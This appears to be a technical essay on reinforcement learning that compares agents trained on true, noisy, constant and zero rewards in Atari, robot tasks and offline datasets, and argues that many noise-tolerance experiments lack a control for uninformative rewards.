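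Where 16 bits are enough for a respectable score, noise can remove nearly all the information in an agent's rewards and still leave enough. Suppose every reward is either 1 or -1, and noise flips 40% of them. Each reward can then convey at most 0.029 bits, so 16 bits would need about 550 rewards. Real learners are much less efficient than this limit, but an Atari agent receives millions of rewards.

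### When a few bits are enough

Selection can only find what is already among the candidates. If a fraction $p$ of random networks play well, the chance that at least one of $N$ does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A random search measures how common good behavior is among untrained networks. A search through 50,000 networks finds a good one more than 99% of the time if one in 10,000 is good, but almost always fails if only one in a billion is.

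For this reason, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) use random guessing to test how difficult a task is in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They drew 10,000 small networks for each of several simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the random networks solved the task, so picking a successful one takes only about five bits of information. In Mountain Car, where the agent has to rock a car out of a valley, none did. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too trivial to test sophisticated algorithms. They also warn that some methods published as "random search" are in fact learning, because they shift their sampling towards earlier successes. The control that Such and colleagues ran doesn't do this.

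### A random network is not random play

A random player picks an action at random at every decision. With 18 actions to pick from, the chance that it holds the same one for a full second, or 15 decisions, is about one in $4 \times 10^{17}$. A network with random weights does this easily, because it maps each screen to an action in a fixed way and successive screens look much alike. It may push left for a whole game, or it may jump whenever a bright shape appears in a certain place.

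Such and colleagues suggest that this consistency helps a search in two ways. An agent that always takes the same action in the same situation gives a clearer test of whether that action is worth taking. Its actions in different situations also tend to be correlated, so it is more likely to reach somewhere new.

Consistency can also be a disadvantage. In Atlantis and Asteroids, the best network from the random search scored lower than random play does in the table. The settings differ, but picking the best network clearly helped little in either game, probably because random firing already hits many targets.

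### Holding one action for the whole game

The simplest consistent policy ignores the screen and always takes the same action. For *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare and colleagues tried all 18 actions in each of 55 games and kept the best, which is equivalent to a random search with 4.2 bits of selection. They also tried a version that makes 5% of its moves at random. The learning agents of the time beat random play and both baselines in only 40 of the games.

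| Game | Best single action | Same, with 5% random moves | Best learning agent of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 16,527 | 8,937 | 8,804 |
| Freeway | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
| Beam Rider | 996 | 755 | 929 |
| Berzerk | 670 | 553 | 501 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | -0.3 | -0.1 |

In Tennis, the best strategy was to refuse to serve, to avoid losing points. The Freeway score presumably comes from holding the joystick up, which gets the chicken across the road about 21 times despite the cars. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward in Freeway, but it may still happen to settle on "up". So a score of about 20 isn't evidence that an agent has used its reward.

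Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, explain why a single action works so well in Centipede. They evolved short programs that a person can read, and one early program always pressed down, left and fire. This keeps the player shooting from the bottom left corner, where few enemies come. A constant action scores 16,527 points, more than the human reference score of 11,963 and the 3,400 to 4,900 that Wilson and colleagues list for three improved versions of DQN.

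Wilson and colleagues' Kung-Fu Master program averaged 57,400 points, against 22,736 for the human, by repeating a crouching punch with an occasional step sideways. It based most of its decisions only on the average brightness of one color channel. Wilson and colleagues find this disconcerting, since such agents "do not seem as if they have learned about the game". Their Boxing program, by contrast, had to follow its opponent to trap it against the ropes.

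In Seaquest, the best random network scored 503, but holding one action with a few random moves scores 451, so the search found little beyond that strategy. The same strategy scores only 175 in Frostbite and nothing in Venture, so the best networks in those games must have been doing something more complicated.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

An agent can also ignore the screen and play a memorized sequence of varied actions, which researchers call open-loop play. This works on the original ALE because the games contain no randomness.

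In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) tested how well networks could play from memory alone. They evolved some networks that were given the screen and others that were given only random noise, which was the same in every game. The noise could serve as a clock but contained no information about the game. Wilson and colleagues report that the networks given noise had the best score in 7 of the 61 games, compared with 5 for those given raw pixels. Networks given a list of the objects on the screen did best in most of the others. The Brute, the search algorithm that replays the best sequence of actions it has found, beat the leading learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

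Agents trained on the true reward can also score well without needing to respond to the screen. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) converted trained networks with a memory into flow charts, in which some steps branch according to what is on the screen. The pixels that most influenced the branching often made little strategic sense, so they tried removing all but one branch at every such step. This lost no points in any of the seven Atari games they studied. The fixed sequences of moves that remained scored 404 in Breakout, 21 in Pong and 2,580 in Seaquest.

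Sticky actions, which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, prevent most of this by disrupting memorised sequences. The Brute's average fell from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders, about the same as random play, and from 621 to 81 in Seaquest. DQN's averages hardly changed. However, sticky actions don't affect an agent that always chooses the same action, so such an agent can still make the 21 crossings in Freeway and use the safe corner in Centipede.

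Such and colleagues did not use sticky actions, so it is unknown how many of their random networks would keep their scores with them. The Frostbite network would be worth testing, because sticky actions can delay a jump and land the player in the water.

### One decision every three seconds

Some agents choose actions fewer than 15 times a second without holding a single action for ever. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) evolved networks that held each action for an extra 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames before choosing again.

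| Game | Best frame skip | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 |
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 |

The best Seaquest agents made one decision every three seconds, or at most 276 in a game of nearly 14 minutes. In Breakout, agents that acted this slowly always scored zero because they could not position the paddle in time. The scores overstate the agents' ability, since each is the average of the best single game from each of five runs, and the networks received a prepared list of objects instead of pixels.

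Braylan and colleagues suggest that holding actions for longer makes behavior more varied across the population. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that a game with fewer decisions is easier to learn, and that this can outweigh the loss of fine control. Both explanations fit the success of random networks, which also tend to hold their actions. Both are also reasons to think that a moderate Seaquest score requires little skill, although a high score does require skill.

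### Why random search beat trained agents

Such and colleagues conclude that some of these games are easier than the low scores of leading algorithms had suggested. Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) provide some support in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*. They used a separate program to process the image and found that networks of only 6 to 18 neurons could then match much larger ones in several games. Easy games would explain why random search scored points, but not why DQN, which had much more information, scored fewer.

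One reason is that DQN was a weak baseline in these three games. The improved versions that Wilson and colleagues list scored between 1,448 and 2,930 in Frostbite, all above random search's 1,164. They still lost to random search in Skiing and Venture, where their best scores were -10,853 and 244. Later agents beat random search in those two games as well. In 2020, Agent57 passed the human reference score in every game, including 4,335 in Frostbite and 1,188 in Venture. The agent that Guo and colleagues trained in 2022 on the game's reward alone scored 13,541 in Gravitar, where random search scored 431.

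Another difference is that random search ranks networks by the actual game score, while DQN trains on clipped and discounted rewards. In Skiing, clipping reduces the large penalty for missed gates to -1. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because ES does not need discounting and did even worse than DQN in Skiing.

Consistent behavior probably accounts for much of the gap between random search and random play, but it doesn't explain random search's wins over ES, which also keeps its weights fixed throughout a game. Such and colleagues suspect that ES and the other trained agents followed small improvements to strategies that were good only compared with similar ones, whereas random search samples widely and cannot get stuck. The genetic algorithm's results fit this explanation, since it starts from the best of many random networks and improves on them in every game.

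## PPO trained on noisy Atari rewards

Researchers who test noise tolerance usually corrupt only part of the reward. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, did this with PPO on seven Atari games. Some scores held up under the noise, others fell sharply, and a correction they derived restored many of them. Their table of Atari scores includes no agent trained on an uninformative reward, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to the scores that held up.

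### The confusion matrix

Wang and colleagues describe noise with a confusion matrix, which lists, for each true reward, the probability of every value the agent might receive. When the true reward is always 0 or 1, two error rates are enough: $e_+$ is the probability that a true 1 arrives as a 0, and $e_-$ is the probability that a true 0 arrives as a 1. If both are 0.3, the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

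with a row for each true reward and a column for each received one.

A single number, the noise weight $\omega$, sets the amount of noise:

$$C = (1-\omega)\,I + \omega N.$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves rewards unchanged, and $N$ determines how the noise changes them. For symmetric noise, $N$ swaps the lowest reward with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. With only two possible rewards, the noise weight is the rate at which rewards flip, so it equals both $e_+$ and $e_-$. A weight of 0.5 destroys the most information because it makes the reward a fair coin toss. At a weight of 1, every reward is wrong, but an agent that knew this could recover all the true rewards.

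### Correcting for known noise

The correction replaces each received reward with a surrogate reward, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. In general, this means multiplying the list of possible rewards by the inverse of the confusion matrix. For rewards of 0 and 1 that flip at rate $e$, it reduces to

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e}{1-2e},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the received reward. At $e = 0.3$, a received 1 becomes 1.75 and a received 0 becomes -0.75. If the true reward is 1, the average is 0.7 × 1.75 - 0.3 × 0.75 = 1. If it is 0, the average is 0.3 × 1.75 - 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.

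Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, the method DQN is based on, still converges to the best policy when it trains on surrogate rewards in a task with finitely many situations, but the surrogate rewards add variance. When rewards are 0 or 1 and flip at rate $e$, their upper bound on the amount of experience needed grows with $1/(1-2e)^2$. This factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 6.25 at 0.3. It is infinite at 0.5, where the noisy reward carries no information about the true one.

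The correction also requires the noise rates. In simple control tasks, the agent can estimate them by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common value as the true one. This works only if most of the rewards are right. The Atari agents received the confusion matrix from the experimenters, so a corrected agent had information that an uncorrected one lacked. At flip rates above 0.5, this information included the fact that a reward of 1 usually meant no points.

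### Scores at three noise levels

The seven games were Air Raid, Alien, Carnival, Ms. Pac-Man, Phoenix, Pong and Seaquest. Wang and colleagues clipped the rewards to -1, 0 or 1 and trained for 50 million steps per game, or 30 million in Pong, with three random seeds. In every game except Pong, the clipped rewards are only ever 0 or 1. Their main table covers five of the games. These are the scores of uncorrected agents in three of them:

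| Game | Noise weight 0.1 | Noise weight 0.3 | Noise weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 538 | 495 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 2,600 | 127 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 409 | 0 |

An early version of the paper labels the rows with their error rates. Its Phoenix scores for $e_+ = e_- = 0.1$ and $e_+ = e_- = 0.3$ match the first two columns, so those columns show symmetric noise. The early table has no scores for 0.7, but the 0.7 column is probably symmetric too, since one would expect scores close to zero in Phoenix and Seaquest if most of the rewards were reversed.

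With the correction, PPO's score on Phoenix at a weight of 0.7 rises from 127 to 4,970. Rewards were flipped equally often for both agents, but the corrected agent scored 39 times as much because it could learn from them. This PPO agent could not have reached such a score by ignoring the reward.

The table omits agents trained on the true reward, and for clarity the paper plots their learning curves only for Pong. The results therefore show how scores fall as noise increases and how much the correction helps, but not what share of the noise-free score agents still reach.

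### What flipped rewards pay for

Symmetric flips do more than blur a 0/1 reward. If the true reward is $r$ and the flip rate is $e$, the agent receives a 1 with probability $1-e$ when $r = 1$ and with probability $e$ when $r = 0$. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (1-e)\,r + e\,(1-r) = e + (1-2e)\,r.$$

The first term is a constant that the agent collects at every step, whether it scores or not. The second is the true reward, shrunk to $1-2e$ times its size. The noise therefore adds a reward for staying alive, like the constant rewards that taught agents to survive in Breakout.

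Most steps in an Atari game bring no points, so the constant can easily become the larger part. Take a game of 1,000 steps in which the agent scores on 20 of them:

| Flip rate | Expected total for staying alive | Expected total for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 700 | -8 |

At a flip rate of 0.3, the agent collects a reward of 300 for staying alive and 8 for scoring. The standard deviation of the total is about 14, which is also larger than the 8 from scoring. At a flip rate of 0.7, the agent loses 0.4 on average each time it scores, while each step alive brings 0.7.

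The change in priorities is just as large when the agent discounts future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the true reward, an agent that scores once every 50 steps can expect a return of about 2 if it stays alive, so by dying it loses as much reward as two scoring steps provide. At a flip rate of 0.3, its expected return is 30.8 and a scoring step adds only 0.4, so by dying it loses as much as 77 scoring steps add. If the software also treated each lost life as the end of an episode, as DQN's did, the agent would face this loss several times per game.

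All of this is an inference from the noise model. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two terms or train an agent on the constant alone, so the Atari results don't show how many points the reward for staying alive produced.

The scores at a flip rate of 0.7 fit the inference. The survival agent of Brown and colleagues scored 1 in Seaquest, where idling is safe. An agent that also loses reward for hitting anything has even less reason to shoot, and the agent in this experiment scored 0. Random play scores 68, so the 0 looks more like learned behavior than a failure to learn. A high score at this flip rate would be a bad sign, because the agent would have to be ignoring its reward.

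In Alien, scoring changes the reward by an average of +0.4 at a flip rate of 0.3 and -0.4 at 0.7, with the same variance, yet the uncorrected agent's score falls only from 538 to 495. In Phoenix, it falls by about 2,500 points between the same two rates. The Alien agent seems to have used hardly any information about scoring at 0.3, although the larger constant at 0.7 may also have affected its play.

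### What the correction removes

The surrogate reward formula only subtracts $e$ and divides by a constant, so it treats false 1s the same as true ones. Below a flip rate of 0.5, the division changes only the scale, which matters little because PPO software usually rescales the advantages in each batch. The subtraction has the main effect, which is to remove the reward for staying alive. Comparing agents trained on noisy and corrected rewards therefore comes close to testing the effect of that reward, as long as both agents face the same flips.

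The early version of the paper gives both scores for all five games:

| Game | Noisy, 0.1 | Corrected, 0.1 | Noisy, 0.3 | Corrected, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,815 | 1,741 | 543 | 1,638 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 3,630 | 920 | 966 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 2,547 | 1,110 | 1,470 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 7,586 | 2,600 | 4,172 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 1,611 | 728 | 409 |

The correction raised the score in eight of the ten comparisons, so the added constant usually lowered the agent's score. Carnival at 0.1 shows how this could happen. The player in this shooting gallery has a limited supply of bullets, so an agent rewarded for each step it stays in the game has a reason to save them. Rewarding survival can make an agent trained on noisy rewards look better in a game like Breakout, but it seems to have made the agent look worse in most of these games.

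Survival may not be the only reason, because a constant added to every reward also forces the value function to learn much larger numbers, which can slow learning even if the agent cannot prolong the game. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward, or subtracted 100 from it, in tasks that do not end. Algorithms that subtracted a running estimate of the average reward were not sensitive to the shift, and this centering was most useful when the shift was large.

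These figures are also rather uncertain. With the correction, flip rates of 0.3 and 0.7 give the agent the same distribution of rewards, because the formula swaps the values for a received 0 and a received 1. The agent should therefore score the same on Phoenix in both cases, but it averaged 4,172 in one and 4,970 in the other. With three seeds, chance can evidently account for a difference of 800 points. The reported benefit also changed between versions. In the early table, the average improvement is 67.5% for a 10% error rate and 46.7% for 30%, while in the later abstract it is 84.6% and 80.8%.

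One row of the early table, with asymmetric noise of $e_- = 0.1$ and $e_+ = 0.3$, doesn't fit the expected-reward calculation. The expected reward is $0.1 + 0.6r$, which has a smaller constant and a stronger signal than with symmetric flips at 0.3. But the uncorrected Phoenix agent scored only 251, compared with 2,600 under symmetric flips, and the corrected agent reached 644. Either these runs went badly by chance or something else about the asymmetric setup made the game harder to learn.

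### Pong and CartPole

Pong has three possible rewards: -1 for conceding a point, 1 for winning one and 0 otherwise. Symmetric noise swaps -1 and 1 but leaves 0 alone, because the middle value stays in the middle when the order is reversed:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\omega & 0 & \omega \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ \omega & 0 & 1-\omega \end{pmatrix}.$$

The expected reward is then $(1-2\omega)\,r$, with no constant term, so the noise gives the agent no extra reason to prolong a rally. On average, the agent still gains by winning points when the weight $\omega$ is below 0.5, but gains by losing them when it is above 0.5.

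The same noise weight also changes far fewer rewards in Pong. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.3 changes about 6 rewards in Pong if 20 points are won or lost, but about 300 in a game with 0/1 rewards. Pong is the only game for which Wang and colleagues plot the true-reward agent, and the only one of the seven where symmetric noise adds no reward for survival and leaves most rewards unchanged. A good result in Pong is therefore weak evidence about the other six games.

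Their experiments on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, come closer to testing the effect of a constant. The true reward is 1 at every step for up to 200 steps, so it only rewards survival. The noise changes it to -1 at rate $e$, making the average reward $1-2e$ per step, which is positive when $e$ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. DQN averaged 187 steps at a rate of 0.1, 173 at 0.3 and 17 at 0.7. Three of the four other algorithms showed a similar pattern, but the fourth, the cross-entropy method, had already fallen to 29 at 0.3. With the correction, DQN averaged 186 at 0.7.

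The reward in CartPole only indicates that staying up is good, and a constant reward of 0.4 indicates this as well as a constant reward of 1. DQN's score of 173 therefore doesn't necessarily show that it tolerates a 30% error rate.

### Noise that averages zero

Many experiments use noise that is zero on average, such as a random number from a bell curve centered on zero. This leaves the direction of learning unchanged. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the discounted sum of the noise from step $t$ onwards, the expected policy gradient becomes

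$$\mathbb{E}\left[(A_t + \varepsilon_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

because $\varepsilon_t$ averages zero whatever the agent does. A longer game collects more noise, but it does not collect more reward on average. For PPO the result is only approximate, since the limit on policy changes and the rescaling of advantages do not respond to rewards in a strictly proportional way.

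Zero-mean noise adds variance. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the noise in a long return has a standard deviation of about 7. The learner has to average over more play to detect the same difference between two actions. Corrected Atari rewards are an example, since a surrogate reward equals the true reward plus zero-mean noise.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) restates a standard result that subtracting a baseline from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The constant 0.3 that uncorrected flips add at each step meets that condition only if the agent's actions can't change the length of the game.

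In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) tested zero-mean noise on four simulated robot tasks. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2, and the table shows PPO's average over all three levels, with 20 seeds for each.

| Task | True reward | Zero-mean noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 2,736 |
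| Walker2d | 2,222 | 2,049 |
| Reacher | -4.9 | -10.1 |

PPO's performance changed little in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, got much worse in Reacher and improved in Hopper. Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore in Hopper. Wang and colleagues make a similar guess about cases where their corrected agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) adds random noise to rewards to encourage exploration and reduces it during training.

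These results are better evidence of noise tolerance than the Atari scores, because they include a true-reward agent for comparison and the noise doesn't add a reward for survival. A baseline trained without the reward would still be useful. In Hopper, the constant-reward agent of Kostrikov and colleagues scored about 1,000, well below the 2,699 that PPO scored with the noisy reward. Unless the difference in algorithms explains the gap, PPO must have learned more from the noisy reward than how to stay upright.

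### Seaquest with and without its reward

Several of the agents described earlier played Seaquest without training on its reward, so their scores are a rough baseline for judging those of PPO trained on noisy rewards.

| Agent | Seaquest score |
|---|---|
| DQN, true reward | 6,309 |
| PPO, flips at 0.1 | 849 |
| Mega-reward, no game reward | 645 |
| Best of many random networks | 503 |
| Curiosity rerun, no game reward | 422 |
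| PPO, flips at 0.3 | 409 |
| Random play | 68 |
| PPO, +1 at every step | 1 |
| PPO, flips at 0.7 | 0 |

The setups differ in their algorithms, amounts of training and treatment of lost lives, so the order of neighboring scores means little. All the noisy scores are poor, since even 849 is a human-normalised score of less than 2%. According to Farama, the foundation that maintains the ALE, each shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points until the player first surfaces with six rescued divers. A score of 409 can therefore be reached with about 20 hits, without a successful rescue.

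On Seaquest, PPO scored 409 at a flip rate of 0.3, no better than agents that pursued curiosity or control and slightly worse than the best random network. That score alone is therefore not evidence that the agent used the reward. The early version of the paper swaps the two Seaquest scores at this flip rate, listing 728 for the noisy agent and 409 for the corrected one. Even 728 is only slightly higher than the mega-reward score.

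Brown and colleagues' survival agent suggests a different conclusion. It used PPO, and its reward of +1 per step is much closer than curiosity to what the flips add. If a constant reward would also have given a score near 1 in this setup, then nearly all of the 409 points came from what was left of the true reward. Another training goal can still reach 400 points in Seaquest, but PPO with a survival reward probably can't, and that matters more for judging whether this agent was learning from its noisy reward.

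### Flipped rewards in 22 games

Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, ran a similar experiment that also included the true reward. They trained PPO on 22 Atari games, with and without flipping 10% of the 0/1 rewards, using five seeds. They were testing a version of PPO that adds a term to the training objective, borrowed from image classifiers that learn from mislabeled pictures. This version beat ordinary PPO in 16 games without noise and in 19 with it.

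These are ordinary PPO's results in six of the games:

| Game | True reward | Flips at 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,128 | 525 | -53% |
| Centipede | 2,961 | 4,759 | +61% |
| Crazy Climber | 86,764 | 71,144 | -18% |
| Gravitar | 371 | 269 | -27% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 837 | 704 | -16% |
| Q*bert | 4,352 | 2,827 | -35% |

In Centipede, noise raised the score by more than half, and the modified PPO's score also rose, from 3,694 to 7,525. Flipping rewards at a rate of 0.1 adds a reward of 0.1 for each step the agent stays alive, and Centipede has the safe corner where holding one action scores over 16,000. An agent rewarded more for survival would be more likely to find that corner. Noise may also have helped the agent explore. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, but one that added a constant 0.1 to the true reward could.

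In Ms. Pac-Man and Gravitar, the reward may have contributed little at the level of skill PPO reached, so noise could do little harm. PPO kept 84% of its Ms. Pac-Man score with noisy rewards, but the curious agent of Santana and colleagues scored 1,358 without the game's reward, considerably more than PPO did with it. In Gravitar, the best random network scored 431, compared with 371 for PPO on the true reward.

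Byun and Perrault chose the games mainly because another algorithm's published scores in them were not close to zero, so changes would be visible. This criterion excludes games where nothing can be learned, but not games where an agent can score well without the reward. A better test of noise tolerance would use games where an agent trained on a constant reward scores poorly.

Results on Alien depend heavily on the setup. At the same flip rate, PPO lost half of its score in this experiment, but in the earlier one, PPO trained on noisy rewards scored slightly higher than PPO trained on corrected rewards. Taking a missing baseline from another paper is therefore risky.

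### The missing control

An experiment needs five arms to measure how much the score of an agent trained on noisy rewards depends on the reward. All five must use the same games, code, amount of training and random seeds.

| Arm | Reward at each step | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| True | Clipped change in score | The score that noise could destroy |
| Noisy | The same, flipped at rate $e$ | The score under test |
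| Constant | $e$ | The effect of being paid to stay alive |
| Zero | 0 | What PPO does without any reward |
| Random play | None, and no training | The usual zero point |

Comparing the noisy and constant arms shows what the agent still learns from the score, while the difference between the constant and zero arms shows the effect of the survival reward by itself.

Experiments need separate arms for zero reward and random play because PPO may not stay close to random play when it gets no reward. Byun and Perrault note that several popular libraries rescale PPO's advantages in each batch by default. If all rewards are zero, the advantages consist only of small errors in the value function, and rescaling turns these errors into full-sized updates. The policy may then drift until it favors one action, which in some games scores far more than random play.

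A constant reward is also easier to learn from than noisy flips, because it has no variance. A stricter version of the constant-reward arm would give the agent a 1 with probability $e$ at every step, regardless of the score. This reward would have the same average as the constant part of the noisy reward and almost the same variance as the noisy reward, but contain no information about scoring.

All trained arms should treat lost lives and the end of the game in the same way. They could also be repeated with episode ends hidden from the agent, so that a constant reward gives it no reason to survive but the reward flips are unchanged. If noisy agents then lost most of their advantage over random play, their original scores probably depended on being rewarded for survival.

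Three seeds are unlikely to be enough. In Q*bert, PPO's average under noise had a standard error of 1,927 with five seeds, larger than the drop of 1,525 that the noise appeared to cause.

### Later work on noisy rewards

In their main results, later papers compare noisy rewards with true ones, or one algorithm with another, instead of running these five arms. Byun and Perrault run the true and noisy arms in Atari. Chen and colleagues run them in robot tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, where their method estimates the noise while the agent learns. Neither comparison includes a zero or constant reward.

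*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained agents on learned rewards with different amounts of error, using three seeds per noise level, and calls the results "surprisingly robust". Performance fell less in Hopper and HalfCheetah than in Swimmer. A reward for survival might explain this in Hopper, but not in HalfCheetah, where every episode runs to the time limit.

CartPole is again the clearest case where the missing control matters. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), vision-language models judged the agent's behavior, and the agent trained on a reward learned from their judgements. The smallest model's judgements had a noise rate of 0.458, barely better than a coin toss, but the agent still achieved a high return and learned faster than it did with more accurate models. The paper attributes this to the learned reward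 still being right in most situations. Alternatively, the learned reward may have been positive nearly everywhere, which would be enough to teach balancing. A control trained on random judgements would show which explanation is right.

Most recent work on noisy rewards concerns language models, where the reward is often a 0 or 1 from a program that checks the answer. The correction is still used there. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds a version of it into PPO for agents that operate a computer, because the model that judges whether they completed a task makes mistakes.

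Other studies vary the noise rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested rates up to 0.5 against a noise-free baseline and found that one model lost at most one percentage point at rates up to 0.2. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes when noise only slows learning and when it reverses its direction. For symmetric 0/1 flips, the reversal happens at a rate of 0.5. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closest to the missing control because it tests noise rates up to 100%. At that rate, accuracy on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 11.4% lower than with clean data.

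## Offline datasets and language models where wrong rewards also work

Outside Atari, several groups have trained the same algorithm once with the true reward and once with a reward that contained no information about the task, a control that the noise experiments lacked. The two versions often performed about equally well. Some of these experiments trained simulated robots on recordings that already showed useful behavior, and the others trained language models on mathematics they had largely learned before.

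### Replacing the reward in a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to find a good policy using only a fixed set of recorded steps, without acting during training. Each step contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Because the rewards are stored in the dataset, an experimenter can replace them all with zeros and rerun the same algorithm.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They were developing a method that learns a reward from people's comparisons of recorded clips, and they wanted to know on which datasets a learned reward could make a difference. They used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and trained agents on the true reward, on zero at every step, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They evaluated four common offline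 algorithms, but their table covers only advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three seeds per score. These are eight of its 17 rows:

| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-UMaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-Medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
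| HalfCheetah-Random | -285.8 | -48.3 | -49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | -285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | -285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-Random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-Medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0% |

In Maze2D, the agent steers a ball to a fixed target. Flow-Merge is a traffic simulation, and HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that should run as fast as possible. In the names of the robot datasets, the last word describes the policy that made the recordings: random, half-trained ("medium") or well-trained ("expert").

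### The degradation percentage

The last column measures how much of the score depends on the reward:

$$\frac{\max\bigl(\text{GT} - \max(\text{AVG}, \text{ZERO}, \text{RANDOM}),\ 0\bigr)}{\text{GT} - \min(\text{AVG}, \text{ZERO}, \text{RANDOM})} \times 100\%.$$

GT ("ground truth") is the score with the true reward, and AVG and ZERO are the scores with the two uninformative rewards. RANDOM is almost certainly the score of a policy that acts at random, not of an agent trained on random rewards, because it is -285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets. An agent trained on five different sets of recordings would not get the same score every time.

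Agents need the reward to do well in Maze2D-Medium. They score 134.6 with it, while the best score without it is 44.8 and the worst is 30.5, so the degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. The ball in the recordings travels between randomly chosen goals, so only the reward indicates which place is the target. Agents trained without it did worse than the random policy.

The reward makes little difference on HalfCheetah-Medium, where the same calculation gives (4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8) = 111.6 / 4,381.8, or 2.5%. The recorded robot already runs fairly well, so an agent can learn to run from the recordings whatever the reward labels are.

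Shin and colleagues call a degradation of more than 20% significant and kept five tasks on that basis. One of them, HalfCheetah-Random, is borderline, since the listed scores give 19.98%. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divided by the size of the true-reward score instead and set the threshold at 25%. The scores are the same in both versions, but HalfCheetah-Random had a degradation of 539% in the earlier one because its true-reward score is only 11. Both versions select the same five tasks, so the choice of tasks is less sensitive to the formula than the percentages are.

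The newer formula has a weakness too. If the three scores without the true reward are nearly equal, the numerator and denominator are also nearly equal, so the result is close to 100% even if the true reward adds only a few points. A low percentage can also mislead. On HalfCheetah-Expert the degradation is zero, but AWR learned little from the excellent data with any reward. It scored only 467.8 with the true reward, far less than it got from the half-trained robot's recordings.

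The later results show that every method can look successful when researchers test reward learning on a dataset that doesn't need a reward. Shin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the clips that people (or, in most experiments, a program) compare. They scored the learned rewards on a scale where the random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. On Maze2D-Medium, the scores ranged from 44 to 86, depending on the method. On HalfCheetah-Medium, they were all between 94 and 103, but the constant reward would score 97.

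### Why zero reward leads to imitation

AWR learns by copying recorded actions, and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the expected return in situation $s$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, every return is zero and the learned value is zero too. Each weight is then $\exp(0) = 1$, which leaves

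$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

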